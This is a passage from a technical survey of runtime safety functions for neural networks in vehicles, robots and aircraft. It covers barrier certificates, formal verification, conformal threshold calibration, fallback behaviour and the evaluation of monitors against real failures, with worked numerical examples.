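Even a perfect count is weak evidence by aviation standards. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such random changes would alter it. That is a long way from one in a billion, and it measures the stability of the answer, not the chance that the answer is wrong. (A limit on the share of failures that a safety function misses requires a different calculation, which uses labelled failures to set the threshold.)

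### Certificates for controllers

A network that controls a vehicle or a robot needs a property that covers a whole series of actions. One way to get this is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the system a number. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, set out three conditions:

- B is zero or higher in every state where the system can start.
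- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or higher, the controller's actions can't push it below zero.

If all three hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. For an invented example, take a car that is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable certificate is:

B = d − v²/10

At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, B is 10, so the car could stop with 10 m to spare. Full braking keeps B constant because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the wall. The third condition therefore holds if the controller always brakes fully by the time B reaches zero. If it coasts instead, B becomes negative and the proof fails.

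For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B, then have to prove that it meets the conditions. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for one satellite approaching another, using six numbers for its relative position and velocity. Checking every state took 50 seconds when B had two layers of 8 neurons, and about four minutes when it had four layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the check hadn't finished after two hours.

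They instead check the certificate during operation. At each step, the monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits on its thrust. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor finds the nearby boundary where B = 0 and checks the conditions there. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so each check reduces to a set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the fallback takes over.

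A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space might need only a few hundred. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the satellite's 100-millisecond control interval.

The number of alarms depends on how far ahead the monitor looks. With a faulty 16-layer certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A failed check means that the certificate was invalid somewhere within the satellite's reach, not that the satellite was about to do something unsafe, so some of the extra alarms may have been unnecessary.

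The guarantee also requires every check to finish on time, so a low average time isn't enough. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the boundary, where there may also be too little time for the fallback to work. The monitor can work without access to the controller's inner workings, but it needs an accurate model of how the satellite moves and correct measurements of its state. In the car example, if a camera network reports the wrong distance to the wall, B will be wrong too.

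### Stable but wrong

A large safe radius shows that the network gives the same answer for all similar inputs, but that answer can be wrong. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag with a certified radius of 0.3, it will make the same mistake on every image within that distance. Brau and colleagues say that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the network is running, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

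A large certified radius can even be a fault. Suppose a distant person in dark clothing covers 10 pixels at night, and each of their 30 colour values differs from the background by 0.05. The images with and without the person are only 0.27 apart. If a classifier answers "empty road" for the image without the person and has a certified radius of 0.3 there, it provably gives the same answer for the image with the person.

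*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a network that is stable but often wrong. The paper proves a property that covers all inputs, rather than only those near one input: if the network's confidence in an answer is above some level, every input within a set distance gets the same answer. For a small network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, this held at any confidence above 0.5, but the network's accuracy was 74%.

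The proof didn't cover fairness either. When Athavale and colleagues allowed a defendant's ethnicity to change, they found cases where the prediction changed even though the network's confidence was above 0.99. They could rule out such cases only at confidence above 0.999, and that proof took almost three hours.

Defenders of proofs can reply that other safety functions don't guarantee correctness either, and that a proof holds for every input it covers, even one chosen by an attacker, while a learned score may fail on new kinds of input or under attack. For example, the attack that changed each colour value by up to 2/255 made softmax confidence worse than chance at telling clean images from attacked ones. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change moves the input a distance of at most about 0.43, so it can't alter any prediction with a certified radius of 0.44.

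Athavale and colleagues also answer the complaint that a proof covers only one image and its surroundings. Once engineers have proved the property, they can use ordinary confidence as a safety score, because any answer above the proven level is stable. This is a good defence against small disturbances and attackers who can make only small changes, but it does little for a car whose main problem is that the detector misses people in the rain.

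### How large a network can be

The radius of a specially built network is quick to compute, but proving a property of an ordinary network takes much more work. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. It usually starts by calculating the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the lowest possible margin after the last layer is above zero, the proof is complete.

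The ranges are often too wide because they are calculated as if the neurons' values varied independently. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU neuron, so 50 neurons could require about 10¹⁵ cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest between 13 verifiers in July 2026. These are some of the networks the verifiers had to work on:

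| Task | Parameters | Input numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

Verifiers can attempt to check networks with over 100 million parameters, but they don't always succeed. The time limit for VGG-16 averaged 20 minutes per question, which is reasonable before deployment but far too long for deciding whether a vehicle should brake. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model in the probe experiments, has about 150 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

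A finished proof can also be wrong in practice. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the network may give a different answer on a real machine for an input very close to the boundary. Verifiers can also have bugs. The contest deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and awarded 10 for a correct one. An AI coding agent built most of the second-place verifier over two months.

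Engineers can avoid the size limit by enforcing a rule on the network's output instead of proving that the network obeys it. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021), an extra layer checks the order of the class scores and rearranges them if they break a rule. One rule for the collision-avoidance networks is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it. In tests, the layer added a delay of less than a millisecond, and the delay doesn't depend on the network's size.

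The final output then obeys the rules for every input, as long as they don't contradict each other. But Leino and colleagues point out that "safety need not imply accuracy". The rule about the approaching aircraft allows any of the four turns, so the network still has to learn which is best. The layer also has to detect when a rule applies. This is easy for the aircraft network, whose inputs include the other aircraft's distance and direction, but harder for a pedestrian detector, which receives only pixels.

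## Setting the threshold and the response to an alarm

To use a safety score, someone must choose the threshold t below which the fallback takes over and decide what the fallback will do. Both choices depend on facts that the score doesn't include, such as how common failures are and how bad a needless stop would be.

### Risk and coverage

Two numbers describe the effect of a threshold: coverage (the share of inputs accepted) and risk (here, the failure rate on them):

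coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t)

risk = P(the network fails | s(x) ≥ t)

Raising t lowers coverage. It usually lowers the risk too, provided that low scores really do go with failures. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off for standard image classifiers, with softmax confidence as the score. The table shows the share of new images each network could classify while keeping its error rate within a target:

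| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 100% | 78% | 87% |

The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on only about 6.5% of images, so it meets the last two targets without rejecting any. On ImageNet, tightening the target from 5% to 2% cuts the remaining coverage by almost half.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

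Choosing the lowest t that meets the target on labelled images the network never trained on tends to miss the target on new data, because a search over many thresholds favours one that looks good partly by luck. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) simulated this method with 200 labelled examples and a 5% target. The error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

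Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure adds a margin for luck. The engineers choose a target error rate r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, and then:

1. Sort the m labelled images by score and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the images it accepts, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving this equation:

   Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, summing over j from 0 to k

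4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat this ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the remaining range each time.

The left side of the equation is the chance of getting k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by the number of steps accounts for the chance that any of the bounds is wrong. With 5,000 labelled images, there are 13 steps. If δ is 0.001 and the network makes 5 errors on the 1,000 images a threshold accepts, the measured error rate is 0.5%, but the bound is about 2%.

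In all of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, the error rate on separate test images stayed within the target. However, the bounds they report look too low for the 99.9% confidence they chose. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted images. They report a bound of 0.99%, but solving the equation for those numbers gives about 1.5%. A 99.9% guarantee would therefore require lower coverage than the table reports.

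In *ShiftGuard*, with 1,000 calibration images, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the best threshold accepted 85% of CIFAR-10 test images. The error rate on the accepted images was only 2.05%, so the margin for chance used up much of the permitted risk. The size of this margin also depends on the type of bound. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 calibration examples, certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 149 accepted examples without an error under the exact binomial bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a common approximation, would need 1,520, so it can't certify that rate with only 200 examples.

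*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from how little the chosen threshold changes when the calibration data change.

### When failures are rare

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unsafe, and a safety function catches 90% of those but raises false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. It catches 90 of the 100 unsafe inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are real. The network fails on 10 of the 9,415 inputs that the function accepts, so the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.11%.

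The same function looks very different when failures are more or less common:

| Unsafe inputs | Alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are real | Failure rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 0.01% |

Improving the network therefore makes a larger share of the alarms false, even if the safety function works as well as before.

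Whether 585 alarms are too many depends on how bad a failure is compared with one use of the fallback. The fallback runs 6.5 times for every failure it catches, so it is worthwhile if a failure is more than 6.5 times as bad as one use, assuming the fallback always prevents the failure. But a threshold can meet this condition on average and still be a poor choice. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 95 of the unsafe inputs and flag 15% of the safe ones. The fallback would run another 995 times to catch five more failures, or 199 times for each.

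*Assured autonomy* (2025) adds two more costs to this trade-off, the delay before an alarm and the workload of the people who review it.

### Calibrating on recorded failures

The procedure above limits the failure rate on accepted inputs, which is 0.11% in the example. Conformal calibration can instead limit the share of failures that the safety function misses, which is 10% in the same example. This share doesn't depend on how common failures are, and engineers can estimate it from failures alone.

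Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used it to build a monitor for test pilots, who fly difficult manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. In their simulation, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should sound an alarm at least 0.25 seconds earlier. They set it up as follows:

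1. Simulate flights with randomly varied aircraft until N = 50 of them have become unsafe. Keep the readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure, and some readings from the safe flights.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings.
3. Give each predicted state y a safety score:

   s(y) = (distance to the nearest unsafe state)² − (distance to the nearest safe state)²

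4. Score the 50 unsafe states in the same way, comparing each with the other 49, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
5. Choose a permitted miss rate ε. In flight, sound the alarm whenever s(y) is no higher than the k-th score on the list, where:

   k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

For a miss rate of 10%, k is 45.9 rounded up, or 46. If a new unsafe flight is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places among their scores. Five of those places are above the 46th score, so the monitor misses at most 5/51 of unsafe flights, or 9.8%.

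The pilot can also watch a p-value, which puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1:

p = (1 + number of recorded unsafe flights with a score of at least s(y)) / (N + 1)

A high p-value here means danger, and the alarm sounds when p reaches ε. Even a state that looks safer than all 50 recorded failures has a p-value of 1/51, or about 2%. If the pilot wants a miss rate below that, the formula requires a 51st score when only 50 exist, so the alarm sounds all the time.

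Setting a threshold for a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 recorded failures, and a 0.1% miss rate requires 999. A simulator can produce these easily, but collecting 999 failures from a pedestrian detector that fails on one image in 1,000 would take about a million labelled images.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 new flights. Its average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε, and it raised fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step. A score based directly on the predicted acceleration did even better, but designing such a score requires knowing the 0.5 g limit, whereas the monitor needs only examples of flights that someone has judged unsafe.

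The limit on misses holds on average over the sets of failures that engineers might have recorded, so a monitor calibrated on an unlucky set can exceed it. With 50 recordings, a target of 10% and a score fixed in advance, about one set in nine gives a miss rate above 15%. The calibration also does not limit false alarms, so if the score is poor, the monitor will meet its target by sounding the alarm on most safe flights too.

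### When new failures are different

All these guarantees hold only if the inputs in use resemble the calibration data. For the flight monitor, the real aircraft has to behave like one of the simulated ones. If it has a fault that the simulation didn't include, the 10% limit no longer applies.

Zhou and Wang tested thresholds on groups of inputs that were absent from calibration. The thresholds had a valid guarantee and should have failed in at most 10% of trials, but on the new groups they failed in 9% to 30%. Using the strictest threshold from any of the calibration groups mostly fixed this, although with a 10% error target it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

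Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a similar problem with networks that detect cars in laser scans. They chose thresholds in clear weather or at short range, then reused them in rain or at long range. Some of the thresholds let the share of false detections exceed the limit, and the others rejected most of the correct detections. In rain, the AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks detections, didn't fall, so a team that checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

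Patel and Jung also show that it is easy to overestimate the amount of calibration data. Successive scans from one drive are very similar, so they aren't independent examples. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of single scans, neither of their two standard datasets was large enough to show that a threshold met any of the limits.

Lin and colleagues let the threshold change during use. Their monitor predicts a simulated car's safety margin over the next five time steps and sounds an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. Once those steps have passed, the monitor compares the prediction with what happened and updates a number δₜ:

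δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the intended error rate (0.1), γ sets the speed of adjustment (0.005), and eₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower δₜ gives a larger allowance. Each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so δₜ settles when about one allowance in ten is too small.

They also retrained the prediction model on cases it had got badly wrong. The table shows the results when a small car in a hallway lost five of its 21 laser beams, and when a racing car met up to five other cars instead of one:

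| Method | Lost beams: collisions predicted | Lost beams: alarms that were real | More cars: collisions predicted | More cars: alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed conformal allowance | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With the lost beams, adapting the allowance caught no more collisions than a fixed one, and nearly all of the improvement came from retraining.

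The adaptive guarantee needs no assumption about the new conditions, but it holds only on average over time. After T steps, the error rate can exceed 10% by up to 21/T, which is 10.5 percentage points after 200 steps, the longest run in the hallway. The errors can cluster where they matter most, and Lin and colleagues found sudden drops in safety at places such as sharp corners. The method also requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether the monitor was right. A car can get this feedback by measuring its distance from a wall, but a pedestrian detector usually gets none when it misses a person.

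### Guarantees for individual inputs

Even if conditions never change, a guarantee that holds on average across inputs may not hold for a particular one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will probably fall after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients. Similarly, a flight monitor with a 10% miss rate could miss every failure caused by one unusual fault.

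A 95% guarantee for each patient would be better, but it is impossible without assumptions about the data. Without them, the ranges would need to have infinite average length, because no finite sample can rule out that patients with a particular set of characteristics are an exception. A safety function with the equivalent guarantee would presumably always sound the alarm.

Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group above a certain size. A crude way to meet it is to set a stricter limit on the overall miss rate. For example, limiting the overall rate to 1% keeps the rate to at most 10% in every group that accounts for at least a tenth of failures. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most a tenth of its failures. But this raises the minimum number of recorded failures needed from 9 to 99. Barber and colleagues proved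 that, for prediction ranges, no method can do substantially better than this.

Engineers can guarantee more if they name the groups in advance. For example, they could calibrate separately for rain and dry weather if they have enough failures from each. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several later attempts to find useful guarantees that fall between one that holds on average and one that holds for each individual input.

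### Choosing the fallback

The simplest fallback is to reject the network's output. This works well for a medical image that a doctor can examine instead, though it takes the doctor's time. It can be dangerous in an object detector, where rejecting an output may mean deleting a box. As Patel and Jung point out, each correct detection that their threshold rejects removes a real car from the planning software's input.

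A system can also alter the input, as O'Brien's safety function did by shortening the robot arm's goal, or alter the action. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared four responses of this kind. In their simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a charged battery, and a metal object that comes close to both terminals could cause a short circuit. When the safety function rejected a movement, the robot did one of four things:

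- hold its position
- retreat from the terminals
- try a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original movement
- calculate the smallest correction that satisfied the safety rule

Holding lowered the share of completed tasks by about 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and it didn't reduce the hazard. The two methods that changed the movement as little as possible left substantially more hazard than retreating. Cao and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding when a movement was dangerous, and all three gave almost the same trade-off between hazard and completed tasks. The choice of fallback mattered much more than the choice of rule, at least in this simulation.

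A vehicle's usual fallback is to slow down or stop, but it has to begin while stopping is still safe. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, call a state recoverable if a robot can take its next action and then still stop safely. They trained a network to recognise unrecoverable states from camera images and used it as a safety function to stop a simulated indoor robot. Without it, the robot's controller was safe in only about 30% of runs. To reduce unsafe runs from 70% to 10%, the safety function could miss at most one in seven unrecoverable states. Park and colleagues chose a threshold that met the 10% limit with 99% confidence, but the robot reached its goal less often because it stopped for good at the first alarm.

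### When stopping is dangerous

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that a walking robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, stopping under control before cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. A walking robot may need the third kind to stay upright.

When a car stops on a road, other people have to react. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a remotely driven car that brakes when it loses its connection. If a human driver is following, a rear-end collision is highly probable, even if the car brakes no harder than a person would.

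*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that caused trouble by stopping. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in one San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. These reports don't show how often stopping causes harm or how many collisions it prevents. They do show a problem that engineers can easily miss when they calibrate a threshold for one car at a time, because the same storm can trigger the fallback in a whole fleet.

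Having several fallbacks can help. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that tries four in order: stopping, backing up to its last safe position, finding a new plan, and asking a person to take control. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each one, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't much use.

### Handing over to a person

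Handing control to a person works only if the person has time to act. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) tested the reverse case, in which an automatic copilot takes control from a human driver when the risk gets too high. The copilot failed in 7% of simulated runs and 13% of real ones. In simulation, it failed mainly because the alarm came after the car had entered a sharp bend, too late for the copilot to recover. A person usually needs longer than a computer to respond. The flight monitor's 0.25 seconds is about as long as the simplest human reaction takes, so a real pilot would probably need an earlier warning. But predicting further ahead is harder and likely to cause more false alarms.

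False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. In the example with 585 alarms, 11 of every 13 are false. If the operator gets used to this and dismisses half the alarms without checking, 55 failures get through instead of 10. A less sensitive function could then be safer. If it caught only 80 of the 100 unsafe inputs but flagged just 1% of the safe ones, it would raise 179 alarms, and almost half would be real. An operator who checked them all would let only 20 failures through.

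Some systems set the threshold according to how much help is available. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that asks a human supervisor to take over from a robot in the most unfamiliar or risky situations, and limits these requests to what the supervisor has time for. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the risk has fallen below a second threshold. Limiting the requests keeps the workload manageable, but the number of alarms then depends on the supervisor's time and not on how much danger is acceptable. The method also defines risk as the chance that the robot will fail its task, not the chance that it will hurt someone.

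## Checking the function against real failures

To find out how much harm the whole system prevents, engineers need more than a good score and a carefully chosen threshold. They have to test the system on failures they didn't use to build it, and work out what would have happened in each case without the safety function.

### The test procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, the score, the threshold and the fallback.
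2. Gather cases that nobody used to train the network or to build, calibrate or choose the safety function. Include ordinary cases as well as failures, because they reveal the false alarms.
3. Run each case without the safety function and record what happens.
4. Run it again with the function, from the same starting point.
5. Compare the harm and the completed work in the two sets of runs.

Freezing the network matters because retraining it changes which inputs it fails on. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) warn in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a result applies only to the network and operating domain tested. If engineers adjust the threshold after seeing the results, they have used the test cases as calibration data and need new ones for testing.

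Shuffling the cases is not enough to keep them separate. Dario and colleagues put all their landing-approach images of a given runway in the same part of the data, because images of one runway are nearly alike. For a pedestrian detector, all the images from one drive might need to stay together.

Testers can easily skip the comparison run, in which the safety function is turned off. If a car brakes each time the function raises an alarm in 40 test drives and hits nobody, the function may have prevented anywhere from zero to 40 collisions, and testers can't tell how many without that comparison.

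### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers report only the AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks inputs over all thresholds, but a working safety function uses only one threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a network fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Score A ranks 90 of the failures as the riskiest inputs and the other ten as the safest. Score B ranks all 100 failures just below the riskiest tenth of the successes. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.9. With no false alarms, A catches 90 failures and B catches none. With 990 false alarms, A still catches 90, while B catches all 100. The better choice depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, which AUROC doesn't measure.

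Henriksson and colleagues found a real case of A's weakness. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with an equal number from another collection and used softmax confidence as the score. The AUROC was 0.857, but the network was wrong on some of the images with the highest confidence, so no useful threshold could have removed all the errors.

They therefore also recommend measuring the share of unfamiliar images that the function still accepts when it rejects 95% of the familiar ones, and the coverage at which the network regains the accuracy it had before the unfamiliar images were added. When failures are rare, they also recommend plotting the share of alarms that are real against the share of failures caught. The AUROC can't show the effect of rarity, because it always compares one failure with one success.

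### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that compare the system with and without its safety function. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is, and M a score for how much of its job the system completes. Averaged over the test cases:

safety gain = S(with the function) − S(without it)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect network) − S(with the function)

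availability cost = M(without the function) − M(with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unprotected network.

For an invented example, take 1,000 simulated drives. Without the safety function, the car hits a pedestrian in 20 of them and completes the other 980. With the function, it avoids 15 of these collisions, but its sudden braking causes three new ones in other drives. It also stops for so many false alarms that it completes only 830 drives. If S is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 for a completed drive and 0 otherwise, the results are:

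- safety gain: (20 − 8) / 1,000 = 0.012
- residual hazard: 8 / 1,000 = 0.008
- availability cost: (980 − 830) / 1,000 = 0.150

The car loses 12.5 drives for each collision prevented. The safety gain would have been 0.015 if we had counted only the failures the function caught and left out the three collisions it caused.

Researchers often use a simpler version that treats each image separately. Safety gain is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the function rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the function accepts, and availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the function rejects. This version needs only labelled images, but it assumes that every mistake is equally dangerous and that rejecting an image is always safe.

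### Single images and whole runs

Guerin and colleagues compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector draws a box in the danger area ahead. The safety function stops the car if the image loses contrast or the boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

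| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the function caught three quarters of the errors and rejected few good images. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car spent 80% less time moving.

The availability cost rose so much because a single alarm ended the run. If 6.5% of frames independently set off a false alarm, about half of the runs would stop within the first ten of their 220 frames. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less time. The accident result is uncertain because only about eight of the 53 runs had an accident without the function.

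A second experiment shows how rejecting a correct output can be dangerous. A drone that has lost its position has to choose a landing zone from camera images. If the safety function rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The function removed about 80% of the hazard across candidate zones, but about a third of the hazard at the places where the drone would actually land, partly because it sometimes rejected the only good zone.

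### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario and colleagues used the image-by-image measures to test whether different kinds of monitor complement each other. They had three monitors around the same runway detector, including their position-and-angle monitor, which did hardly better than chance.

The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. The 2,212 test images, also synthetic, showed another 79 runways. The detector was wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count as correct.

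The three monitors worked as follows:

- The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, as before.
- The familiarity monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
- The box monitor applied the Outside-the-Box method to the detector's inner values, using only correct detections to draw the boxes.

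The first two monitors check the image or the flight data before the detector runs, while the box monitor needs the detector's response. The table gives the results as shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the detector's error rate on the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
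|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and familiarity | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Familiarity and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

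The three monitors' individual safety gains add up to 12.7%, and their combined gain when used together was 9.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary because the combined gain is fairly close to the sum. The monitors did catch many different errors, but three monitors that rejected images at random would also do that. If each monitor had caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the combined gain would have been about 10.2%, slightly more than they achieved.

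All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of them. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance, since the detector was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected. Adding the other two lowered the error rate on accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7% and raised the availability cost from 6.6% to 31.1%.

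The monitors differed more on altered images. Dario and colleagues applied brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise to every test image, each at three strengths. The position-and-angle monitor can't detect such changes, so they tested only the other two. Four of the 15 cases show the range of results:

| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Familiarity: errors caught | Familiarity: good images rejected | Box: errors caught | Box: good images rejected |
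|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

(All figures are shares of all images with that alteration.)

The familiarity monitor caught every error under noise, but only by rejecting almost every image. That may be the right response to a broken camera, but in mild noise the detector was still right on two thirds of the images. On medium frosted blur, the monitor did worse than chance because it rejected a larger share of the images the detector got right than of those the detector got wrong.

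The box monitor did much worse than chance in severe noise. The detector failed on 82% of all the images, but on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected. One likely reason is that this monitor examines the values behind each box the detector draws, and a detector that misses the runway may draw no boxes.

These results support using a familiarity monitor to detect damaged images and a box monitor for the rest, but they don't show that either monitor is ready to use. Dario and colleagues say the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems. The researchers also left out the dataset's real landing footage, because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images.

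### Where the failures come from

The value of a test depends on the source of its failures. From the least to the most realistic, the main sources are:

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Whether the function responds to a known disturbance, such as fog of a given strength | How often the disturbance occurs, and whether the real one has the same effect |
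| Simulation | What happens after an error, with and without the function | Whether real roads, sensors and people behave like the simulated ones |
| New datasets | How the function handles mistakes on real inputs from other places and equipment | Whether those mistakes would have caused harm |
| Recorded field failures | How often and when the system fails in actual use | What would have happened if nobody had intervened |

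Only a simulator lets engineers repeat the same scene with and without the safety function, so an accurate one provides the best evidence of whether the function prevents accidents. Altered images are good for checking a list of known dangers. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every threat identified in the safety analysis, because a monitor may handle one threat well and another badly.

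New datasets can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The melanoma classifier in O'Brien's thesis, for example, did far worse on images from other medical centres. Such datasets have labels, but the inputs a system receives in use often don't. Teams therefore often track changes in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry documents. As the two-leaf pedestrian example showed, such changes can occur whether accuracy improves or worsens. Naveed and colleagues also cite a review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare.

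### Takeovers on test drives

Test drives of automated cars are an unusually good source of field failures, because a safety driver is there to take over. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, used six months of BMW test drives around Munich in all kinds of weather. They contained 2,549 takeovers, some started by the driver and the others by the car's safety system.

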